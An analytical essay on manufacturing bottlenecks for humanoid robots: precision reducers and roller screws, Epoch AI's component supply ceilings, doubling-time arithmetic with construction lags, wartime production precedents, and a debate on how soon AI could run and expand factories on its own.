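The cup's wall is less than a millimetre thick, and its surface may deviate by no more than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as it turns. An ordinary clamp would bend the wall, and the teeth would be inaccurate once it sprang back. EMAG instead holds the cup on a mandrel that expands evenly under hydraulic pressure and whose own deviation must stay within 3 to 5 micrometres as it turns. A steel part 140 millimetres across grows by nearly 2 micrometres for each degree it warms, so EMAG cools the machine's drives with water. The maker then checks the spacing, shape and centring of the teeth.

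The other two parts need less work. *Introducing Kinematic Fundamentals of Strain Wave Gear for Robotic Arm Joint* describes how makers cut the ring's inner teeth by power skiving, a newer process for internal gears. In EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots*, one machine turns, mills and grinds the wave generator without anyone moving the part.

In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut and share the load. The nut is the hardest part to make. The example in EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* is about 150 millimetres long, with a hole only 20 millimetres wide. Lathes shape it while the steel is soft, then a furnace hardens it, which distorts it slightly. Another machine turns and grinds the outside back to shape. Because the hole is so deep and narrow, the lathe that cuts the thread inside it has to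 support its tool at both ends to keep it from bending and chattering. A grinding wheel then finishes the thread until the spacing from one turn to the next is accurate to within 2 micrometres.

The shaft needs a similar sequence. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* lists turning, drilling a hole down the middle, hardening, grinding the outside twice and finally grinding the thread. The rollers also need threads. In *Statistical Analysis of Planetary Roller Screw Thread Machining Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) attribute the large gap in load, accuracy and efficiency between Chinese and foreign roller screws to the difficulty of grinding fine threads in hardened steel. China has plenty of machine tools and strong reasons to catch up, so knowledge seems to be part of what is scarce.

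Manufacturers publish tolerances for these parts but seldom the machine hours needed to make them. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) reports that conventional machining of strain wave gears takes minutes per step. If the cup, ring, cam and bearing need a dozen five-minute steps in total, the gear takes about an hour of machine time. Hardening takes many hours, but a furnace holds many parts at once. A roller screw has a deep thread and perhaps ten rollers to grind, so it could easily take several hours of machine time. These machine-time estimates are guesses and could easily be off by a factor of a few in either direction.

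The machines that do this work contain the same kinds of parts. A thread grinder moves its wheel along a precision screw, and the wheel's spindle runs in precision bearings. EMAG lists machine tools among the uses of roller screws, and Harmonic Drive lists machine tools and chip-making equipment among the uses of its gears. So when gear makers expand, they compete with robot makers for precision parts.

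### Which part would run out first

In its April 2026 survey, Epoch AI estimated how many humanoid robots factories could build in a year from the world's supply of each major component. Its researchers divided the estimated annual production of each component by the number in one humanoid. This assumes that robots take the whole supply and every other user goes without, so the practical limits are lower.

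Humanoids have 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design. *Production reimagined*, by the German car-parts and bearing maker Schaeffler, gives a similar figure of about 30 actuators per robot. Epoch AI's reference robot, a cheap to mid-priced model without very dexterous hands, has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, go in joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, in which a lobed disc rolls inside a ring of pins, go in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, or about 30 times the number built in 2025. It also makes about 12 million strain wave gears a year, which are used in wrists and fingers, enough for a million robots at 12 each.

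The table lists Epoch AI's ceilings. The last column shows how much the output of each part would have to grow to supply 54 million humanoids a year, the earlier estimate, based on floor space, of what a converted car industry could make.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current world output | Growth needed for 54 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 108-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 108-fold |
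| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 54-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 43-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 43-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 36-fold |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 22-fold |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | 22-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 14-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 12-fold |

Epoch AI thinks its figures for the parts below the reducers are probably too low, because few of their makers publish production data. Many other parts don't limit production. The world makes 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, and tens of billions of bearings a year. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras, so 54 million would need perhaps 5 per cent.

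The supply of cycloidal reducers is probably tighter than it looks. An industrial robot arm typically has three or four in its larger joints, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 would have used around 2 million, nearly the whole supply. An automated industry would need more arms as well as more humanoids.

Epoch AI's figure of 12 million strain wave gears a year may be too high. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter essay on robot supply chains, puts the Harmonic Drive group's share of the world market at about 85 per cent, so the group would have to make more than 10 million of those gears. But the same essay puts the capacity of the group's Ariake plant, in Japan, at 220,000 a month in 2022, or 2.6 million a year. The group has other plants, including its largest, but Michael's *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* says that its parent company is running its plants at only half capacity.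 Chinese shipments of these gears for robots were only 1.4 million in 2025, according to an estimate in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). Epoch AI may be counting small or simple gears that the other sources leave out. If world output were 4 million, strain wave gears would be the scarcest part and would limit production to about 330,000 humanoids.

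If the largest maker has enough idle capacity to double its output without building anything, a ceiling based on current output is too low for the first year or two of a boom.

### How much a slow part slows the whole

A part can be scarce now without having much effect on how fast a mature industry could double, because a slow plant counts in the weighted sum only in proportion to its goods' share of a new factory's weight. Suppose that 99 per cent of a new factory's weight comes from plants with an own-mass time of 4 weeks, and 1 per cent from plants that take 260 weeks, or five years. The total is

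0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 260 = 6.6 weeks.

The slow 1 per cent adds 2.6 weeks to the total, even though its plants take 65 times as long as the others to make their own weight. If the slow plants took 2,600 weeks, the total would be about 30 weeks, 26 of them due to those plants.

We can roughly estimate the own-mass time for reducers. Harmonic Drive (2026) sells a surgical-robot actuator that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, including the gear, motor, brake, encoders and electronics. If the gear is about a third of that, it weighs about half a kilogram. If each gear takes an hour of machine time, a 10-tonne machine running 6,000 hours a year makes 3 tonnes of gears a year, so its own-mass time is 3.3 years. Including furnaces, measuring rooms, assembly and the building might triple the weight of the plant and raise this to 10 years.

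A finger gear that weighs 7.86 grams but takes the same hour to make would have an own-mass time of about 640 years. But its share of the factory's weight is smaller by the same factor, so the product of the two doesn't change. Each gear ties up the same 5 kilograms of plant for a year, whatever it weighs. The lightness of precision parts therefore has no effect on the result, which depends on how many such parts a new factory contains and how long they occupy the machines.

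The table applies this to the car plant from the earlier estimate, which weighs 500,000 tonnes and has 6,000 humanoids. It assumes that each humanoid has 30 main reducers, that precision parts make up 2 per cent of the 50,000 tonnes of machinery, and that an AI processor and its memory contain 50 grams of silicon. The own-mass time for chips is the earlier figure, which is based on an assumed weight for the chip factory.

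| Part of the new plant | Weight (tonnes) | Own-mass time | Weeks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reducers in the humanoids | 90 | 10 years | 0.1 |
| Finger gears, 100 in each humanoid | 4.7 | 640 years | 0.3 |
| Precision parts in the machinery | 1,000 | 10 years | 1.0 |
| Chips in the machinery, at 10 grams per tonne of the whole plant | 5 | 3,300 years | 1.7 |
| Chips for 10 AI processors per humanoid | 3 | 3,300 years | 1.0 |

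Together these raise Fremont's own-mass time from 32 weeks to about 36. The precision parts in the robots, which get most of the attention, matter less than those in the machinery.

The result depends on the guesses. If every precision part took ten times as much machine time, the first three rows would add 14 weeks instead of about one and a half. The time that chips add depends mostly on how much computing the AI needs. With 100 processors per robot, chips would add 10 weeks, and with 1,000 they would add two years. The sum also counts a tonne of grinding machine as no harder to make than a tonne of floor, so it understates the time that precision plants add. Binder's model avoids this flaw by counting plant in dollars. In that model, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time by less than a factor of two.

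The objection is much stronger when the robots themselves are the product. If a 60-kilogram humanoid contains 15 kilograms of reducers, the reducers are a quarter of the output's weight. If a reducer factory takes 10 years to make its own weight in reducers, they add two and a half years to the overall own-mass time. This applies to Shulman's billion humanoids a year, and to any plan to build robots faster than the factories and mines they would work in.

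### The early shortage

The weighted sum describes an industry that already has the right mix of plants. Until today's industry reaches that mix, the scarcest part limits output, however little it weighs. A company with steel, motors and batteries for 54 million humanoids but reducers for 500,000 can build only 500,000.

Going from 500,000 to 54 million takes nearly seven doublings. 绿的谐波 (2026), the Chinese reducer maker known in English as Leaderdrive, reported that its revenue grew by 47 per cent in 2025 and by 43 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. At 47 per cent a year, output would double every 22 months and grow 108-fold in 12 years. Revenue growth probably understates unit growth, because prices have been falling. Global Times cites a forecast by China Insights Consultancy that Chinese shipments of strain wave gears for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in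 2030. At that pace, shipments would double every 15 months, and output would reach 54 million humanoids in eight and a half years.

Based on the makers' current plans, Epoch AI considers a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 to be reasonable minimums. If demand for robots suddenly surged at the end of 2027, it thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase by the end of 2030 is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Over those three years, output would double every 7 to 11 months, and at that pace the 108-fold increase would take four to six years. Epoch AI says things would have to go unusually well for production to exceed 15 million humanoids a year by 2030.

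These figures assume that people run the expansion. Epoch AI leaves out robots that help build robots and AI that directs the work, both of which the argument for an industrial explosion assumes. With them, the limit would be how quickly precision machines can make more precision machines.

Suppose the precision parts in a new grinding machine take 500 hours of work on existing machines. One machine running 6,000 hours a year could do that work in a month. If a tenth of all precision machine time went into making more such machines, and new machines started work immediately, their number would double in about seven months. If half went into it, their number would double in six weeks, but only half the machine time would be left for robot gears. If the parts took 2,000 hours, all these times would be four times longer. An owner who wanted the most robots in five years would therefore begin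 by making few robots and many grinding machines.

That calculation counts only machine time. Someone also has to cast the machine's bed, align its slides, test it and get customers to accept its parts. McKinsey expects demand to grow faster than suppliers can add capacity that has passed this testing. AI might shorten the tests that consist mostly of engineers examining results, but running a gear for the 10,000 hours it has to last takes over a year. Engineers can shorten this by testing under heavier loads, but they risk missing failures that appear only with time.

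### Ways round the shortage

Epoch AI is optimistic mainly because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres, a thousand times looser than the nanometre tolerances of chips, and their factories don't need clean rooms. The bearing industry supports this view, since it makes tens of billions of parts a year and grinds many of them to within a few micrometres. Parts this precise can be made quickly and in large numbers if demand is high enough to justify automatic production lines.

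Until now demand has been too low. McKinsey describes a circle in which suppliers won't build dedicated lines for so few robots, and robots stay expensive without those lines. The investment needed is modest. Global Times, citing Zhiyan Consulting, puts China's market for strain wave gears at $570 million in 2025. At two dollars of plant per dollar of yearly sales, an industry 30 times that size would need about $34 billion of plant, roughly a tenth of what US manufacturers spent on structures and equipment in 2022. Money would not solve the knowledge problem that Chinese screw makers have run into, but there is some evidence that a newcomer can overcome it. The Body Problem reports that Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market for strain wave gears has roughly tripled since 2018.

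Makers are also trying to replace slow processes with faster ones. Schaeffler plans to press strain wave gears into shape from 2027, instead of cutting them. The Robot Report says that key steps would then take seconds, use over 75 per cent less material and cut manufacturing costs by more than 25 per cent. The company has supplied more than 2 million pressed gears over the past ten years. All of this is Schaeffler's own account, which claims comparable torque and efficiency but doesn't mention wobble. If cutting the metal were most of the expense, going from minutes to seconds should save far more than a quarter of the cost, so the other steps or the presses are probably expensive.

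Screw makers face a similar choice. They can press the thread into a blank by rolling instead of cutting it, which takes two to three seconds per thread and yields 15 to 60 parts a minute on automated lines, according to Power Transmission Engineering's *Precision Thread Rolling Process for High Accuracy Lead Screws*. But if the maker hardens the part afterwards, the furnace distorts it, and it has to be ground to correct the distortion. Researchers in China are working on cutting hardened ball screws with a lathe instead of grinding them. According to Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research*, the work has so far produced a theoretical foundation rather than a production method.

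Designers can sometimes do with less precision. Qiao, Jia and Liu (2026), in *Mechanism of Machining Error Effects on a Novel Planetary Roller Screw Mechanism*, modelled a screw for humanoid joints and found that errors of up to 0.03 millimetres in the thread diameters of the shaft and rollers changed the play along the screw by no more than 2 micrometres. Off-centre parts were worse, because they made the play rise and fall as the screw turned. A maker could therefore take more care over centring and less over diameter. These results are calculated, though, and a real joint also has to survive wear.

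Robots can also work with less precise hardware if they can see what they are doing. Michael found that collaborative robots, the light arms that work beside people, are on average 2.6 times less precise than traditional industrial arms, and says that AI can make up for some of the difference. This weakens Coral Capital's argument that software can't efficiently correct a loose joint, although the two disagree more about cost than about whether it can be done. But China, which makes nearly all its own textile robots, imports 69 per cent of its car-making robots. Michael notes that car plants typically need greater precision, and the industries that make machines are more like car plants than textile mills.

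Hands are the most difficult case. Epoch AI's ceiling assumes a robot without very dexterous hands, and Epoch AI warns that reducer demand per robot could triple or more if the industry follows Tesla's latest Optimus. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body and 50 in both hands together, whereas Epoch AI estimates roughly 50 per hand. Adding the hands makes the total nearly three times the body's by McKinsey's count and more than four times by Epoch AI's. If every finger actuator used a strain wave gear, the world's 12 million would be enough for about 190,000 humanoids on McKinsey's figure and 110,000 on Epoch AI's. Makers would also need different production lines for gears so small, so spare capacity for hip and shoulder gears may not help.

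Most robots probably don't need such hands. Epoch AI expects the early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, which it says don't require full dexterity. It points to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose robots have done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Binder makes the same argument, noting that people farm and weld with a split hook, a cable-operated prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He adds that once machines do the work, a factory can bolt a tool directly to a robot arm instead of giving the arm a hand to hold it. Small mechanisms, including precision gears, may be harder to assemble this way.

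If only one humanoid in five had finger gears, 50 per robot, the average number of strain wave gears per robot would rise from 12 to 22. The 12 million gears would then be enough for about 550,000 robots, and the planetary and cycloidal reducers in the larger joints would still run out first.

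## How fast factories have actually been built

Even a company with all the gears it needs takes time to put up a building, install machines and get them working together. The own-mass formula leaves out this time. A press that leaves its maker in January may not stamp a saleable panel until the autumn.

### From groundbreaking to full output

Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of a fast build. Tesla broke ground on 7 January 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019), and Epoch AI counts 8 months from then to the first trial cars. Tesla put it at about 10 months in its earnings report, according to Sixth Tone's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Ready for Production*. An analyst quoted in BloombergQuint's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* called the pace "quite fast, even by Chinese standards".

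Epoch AI thinks a Chinese builder with unlimited money and huge demand could probably build a factory in 6 to 9 months. It says 10 to 12 months is more usual in China, and that similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Older data support the Western figure. In *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, Brooks (2000) timed new plants from newspaper and trade-journal reports and found that they took about two years on average in most industries. US manufacturing projects costing $10 million or more that finished in 2021 and 2022 took 17.9 months on average, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. Those projects cost $48.5 million on average, so most were far smaller than a car plant.

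Small projects finish sooner. In the same Census data, manufacturing projects worth less than $250,000 took 3.7 months. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied large construction projects in India and found that a 1 per cent increase in size was associated with a 0.18 per cent increase in build time. At that rate, a project ten times as large takes about 50 per cent longer. Brooks found that size generally made little difference, perhaps because all the plants in the sample belonged to big listed companies.

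Constructing the building is the simpler part of the job, and Epoch AI says that setting up the production line matters more. Engineers have to install the machines and qualify them, which means showing that each one makes good parts reliably. They also have to develop the process by working out the settings, speeds and order of steps needed to make the product. Workers need training too, but Epoch AI thinks most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so they can be trained during construction.

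Factory conversions show how long the production line takes to set up, because the building is already standing. Epoch AI estimates that fully retooling a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars, about as long as a Chinese company might need to build a new plant. Tesla's conversion at Fremont took about five months from the last cars to the first robots. Part of that time was spent clearing out the old line, which isn't necessary in a new plant.

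Trial production is also far below full output. The Shanghai plant's planned capacity was 500,000 cars a year, according to Xinhua. Tesla delivered the first cars on 30 December 2019, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024), but the plant came close to full capacity only in its second year, 2021. In 2020 it fell short by about 8 months of planned output, so by the end of that year it had made about as many cars as a plant that opened at full capacity 20 months after groundbreaking. The pandemic probably explains some of the shortfall, and Tesla was still adding lines to the site.

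### When demand jumps

The construction time of a single plant shows how long one copy takes. To see how fast a whole industry can grow, Epoch AI collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column converts the growth factor after the shock into a doubling time.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
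|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 5 months |
| Small drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1x | 1.7x | 16 months |

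Epoch AI concludes that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Planes, tanks and shells fall within that range, but drones (1.2) and rubber (4.65) do not. The rubber industry started from almost nothing, so its growth factor was bound to be large, and it still took four years to build even with government money and wartime urgency. The drone figure is a world total, which probably hides a much faster rise in Ukraine, where makers began in small workshops and reached over 2 million drones a year without traditional factories.

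Aircraft are probably the best precedent for robots. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, so output doubled about every nine months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, counting all kinds of aircraft, reports that output doubled each year from 1940 to 1942. Before the war an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car, according to an article by Brian Potter excerpted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). At today's price a humanoid costs nearly 80 times as much per kilogram as a car. Output of a product that is expensive for its weight and has little mass production behind it can therefore still double every year when a government will buy all of it.

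Shulman and Todd both cite the conversion of existing factories as a reason for optimism, but the war also shows its limits. When Ford started making aircraft engines, its existing tools suited only about a tenth of the work, and it had to have new ones built for the rest. American machine-tool makers raised their yearly output about fiftyfold during the war to meet this kind of demand.

Without a shock, robot makers have grown at very different speeds. On Epoch AI's 2022 to 2025 trend, output doubles every 6 months for humanoids, every 10 months for four-legged robots, and every 98 months, or about eight years, for robot arms. The humanoid trend would lead to about 75 million a year in 2031, but it starts from a tiny base, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand requires no new supporting industry. Tesla shipped fewer than 500 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm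 Omdia, cited in Leung (2026), *Tesla leader believes Shanghai factory operations will play a role*. The slow growth of robot arms is also a poor guide to how fast output could grow, because it reflects how many arms customers wanted, and sales picked up again when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s.

Wartime growth may overstate what an AI-run build-out could do. Governments could order whole industries to switch to war production, and the aircraft industry drew its metal, tools and workers from a much larger economy that was growing more slowly. US manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling about every three years, and some of that growth came from plants the Depression had left idle. An automized industry could also draw on the existing economy at first, but once it made up most of the economy, it would have to make everything it needed.

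Other features of the war point the opposite way. Aircraft makers ran short first of factories and machine tools, then of materials, and finally of workers, a shortage that AI and robots are supposed to remove. Growth also stopped for lack of demand. By the spring of 1944 the factories were making more aircraft than the armed forces could use, according to the Centennial of Flight Commission, and output began to fall. Epoch AI notes that robots able to do much of the world's manual work could be worth far more than any product in its table, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck.

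### Adding the lag to the formula

Suppose that every tonne of new plant waits a time L before it starts work. The plant that starts work today is then what the factories made L months ago:

dM/dt = M(t − L)/T.

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) when the factories made those parts, so

gT = e^(−gL).

With no lag, g is 1/T, as before. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a mathematical survey, gives the same equation for an economy in which investment takes a fixed time to become productive. The equation's solution is that economy's maximum growth rate. The approach goes back to the economist Michał Kalecki in 1935.

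It can be solved by trial and error. If T is one month and L is 8 months, g is about 0.2 a month, because e^(−1.6) is about 0.2. The stock then doubles every 3.5 months. The table gives doubling times in months for this and other cases. Its second and fourth rows use the earlier estimates for Fremont.

| Own-mass time | No lag | 8-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
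| 7 months (Fremont with building) | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 12 months | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| 30 months (Fremont with suppliers) | 21 | 26 | 34 |

The stock of factories can double faster than a single factory can be built because many are under construction at once. A plant with a T of one month makes eight times its weight in parts before its first copy opens. Once growth is steady at that pace, unfinished factories hold about four tonnes of plant for every tonne in operation.

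The first doubling takes much longer. With an 8-month lag, nothing new opens for eight months, and it takes another month for a full month's output from the original plant to come into use, so the stock doubles after nine months. With a 24-month lag, it doubles after 25 months. Epoch AI's scenario of a surge in demand for humanoids has a similar delay, because companies would spend much of the first year building capacity.

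Making the plant more productive does little to offset a long lag. Cutting T from a month to a week, with the lag still at 8 months, only reduces the doubling time from 3.5 months to about 2. With a T of one month, the stock could double every four weeks only if new copies were running within about 12 days of their parts being made. With a T of one week, the copies could take about ten weeks. An own-mass time of a few weeks can therefore support doubling in a few months, but doubling in weeks also requires much faster building.

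If T is a year or more, the lag matters less. Binder's model has a T of well over a year and assumes fairly short lags, so adding them lengthened his doubling time by only about two months.

The time from groundbreaking to opening is only a rough guide to L, which starts when a factory makes a part. Concrete for the floor sits unused for the whole build, while a welding robot that arrives in the last month sits unused for only weeks. If materials and machines arrived evenly over 8 months and the plant then opened at full output, a plant with a T of one month would double its stock in about two months instead of 3.5. A slow start after opening lengthens the doubling time. If every tonne waited the 20 months that Shanghai effectively took, doubling would take a little over six months. Planning before groundbreaking mostly doesn't add to L, because no parts are waiting and an owner can plan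 the next plant while building the present one.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, assumes that some investment becomes productive almost at once and some much later. If the average delay equals T, growth falls to about 62 per cent of its rate without delay. The review calls this effect small enough to ignore beside its other uncertainties, which is reasonable for the T of about 18 months that it uses. With a T of one month and an average delay of 8 months, however, the same model cuts the growth rate by 70 per cent. The review therefore doesn't justify ignoring the delay in arguments based on the few weeks a car plant takes to make its own weight in cars.

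### Could AI build faster?

Owners have some control over how long a project takes. Fernandes and Rigato cite the Pentagon, whose builders worked around the clock to finish ahead of schedule, and whose cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million. Their own evidence comes from India, where large-scale audits that began in 2015 forced some banks to set aside more money for bad loans, and those banks lent less. Companies that depended on them started fewer projects but finished the ones under way sooner, apparently because they wanted the income earlier.

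A typical step up in exposure to the shock raised the rate at which companies completed projects by only about 6 per cent. Brooks found that booms and recessions did not change building times. But the reward for speed would be far greater in an industry that copied itself. A plant with a T of one month loses its own weight in goods for every month it opens late. If those goods were worth as much per tonne as the plant, an owner could recover an overrun like the Pentagon's by opening a month early.

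A company can pay for extra shifts, but it may find the knowledge of how to run the plant harder to buy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed this in Asterisk while debating when AI systems could, without any human help, maintain and expand the mines, power plants and factories they depend on. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

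Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because much of what the staff know has never been written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. He also argued that physical businesses grow slowly even when the technology works. He had once written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company making them had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He said Waymo had working self-driving cars but would still need years to expand, partly because it takes time to build factories and get regulatory approval.

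Cotra argued that companies would train AI on jobs that depend on tacit knowledge because automating them would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also expected demand for AI chips to push companies to automate chip-making. Lee wasn't sure that staff limited a chip factory's output, and suspected that the hard part of building chip factories in America was moving the Taiwanese expertise there.

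Ford's experience with the B-24 bomber gives each of them some support. Drawings existed for only about four-fifths of the aircraft, and aircraft makers of the time often left tolerances off their drawings because skilled workers knew what to do. Ford had to turn 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 before it could build the bomber with people new to the work. Recovering the knowledge was slow, as Lee would expect, but once Ford had it on paper, inexperienced workers could use it.

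AI might gain more than Ford did from recorded knowledge, since every copy of a model would have what one copy had learned. Tacit knowledge would then delay the first plant of each kind much more than the tenth. But some of it would remain local. If each machine in a chip factory has its own quirks, part of the process has to be relearned at every new plant, through trial runs that each take as long as the process they test.

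Cotra and Lee didn't estimate how long an AI that already had the skills would need to build a factory, but the gap in construction times between China and the West gives some idea of how much time better organisation can save. Chinese and American car plants need similar concrete and presses, so most of the extra year or more in the West probably comes from permits, contracts and working practices. AI could help with some of those, but permits depend on governments.

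There is much less evidence about building faster than the best Chinese projects. American contractors put up some wartime factories in as little as 30 days, and Wuhan built hospitals within weeks in 2020, but those times don't include installing, testing and adjusting a production line. If AI and robots cut the whole lag from 8 months to 3, a plant with a T of one month would double its stock every two months. Doubling much faster than that would probably require small units that can start work separately instead of large single plants, since small projects take less time to build.
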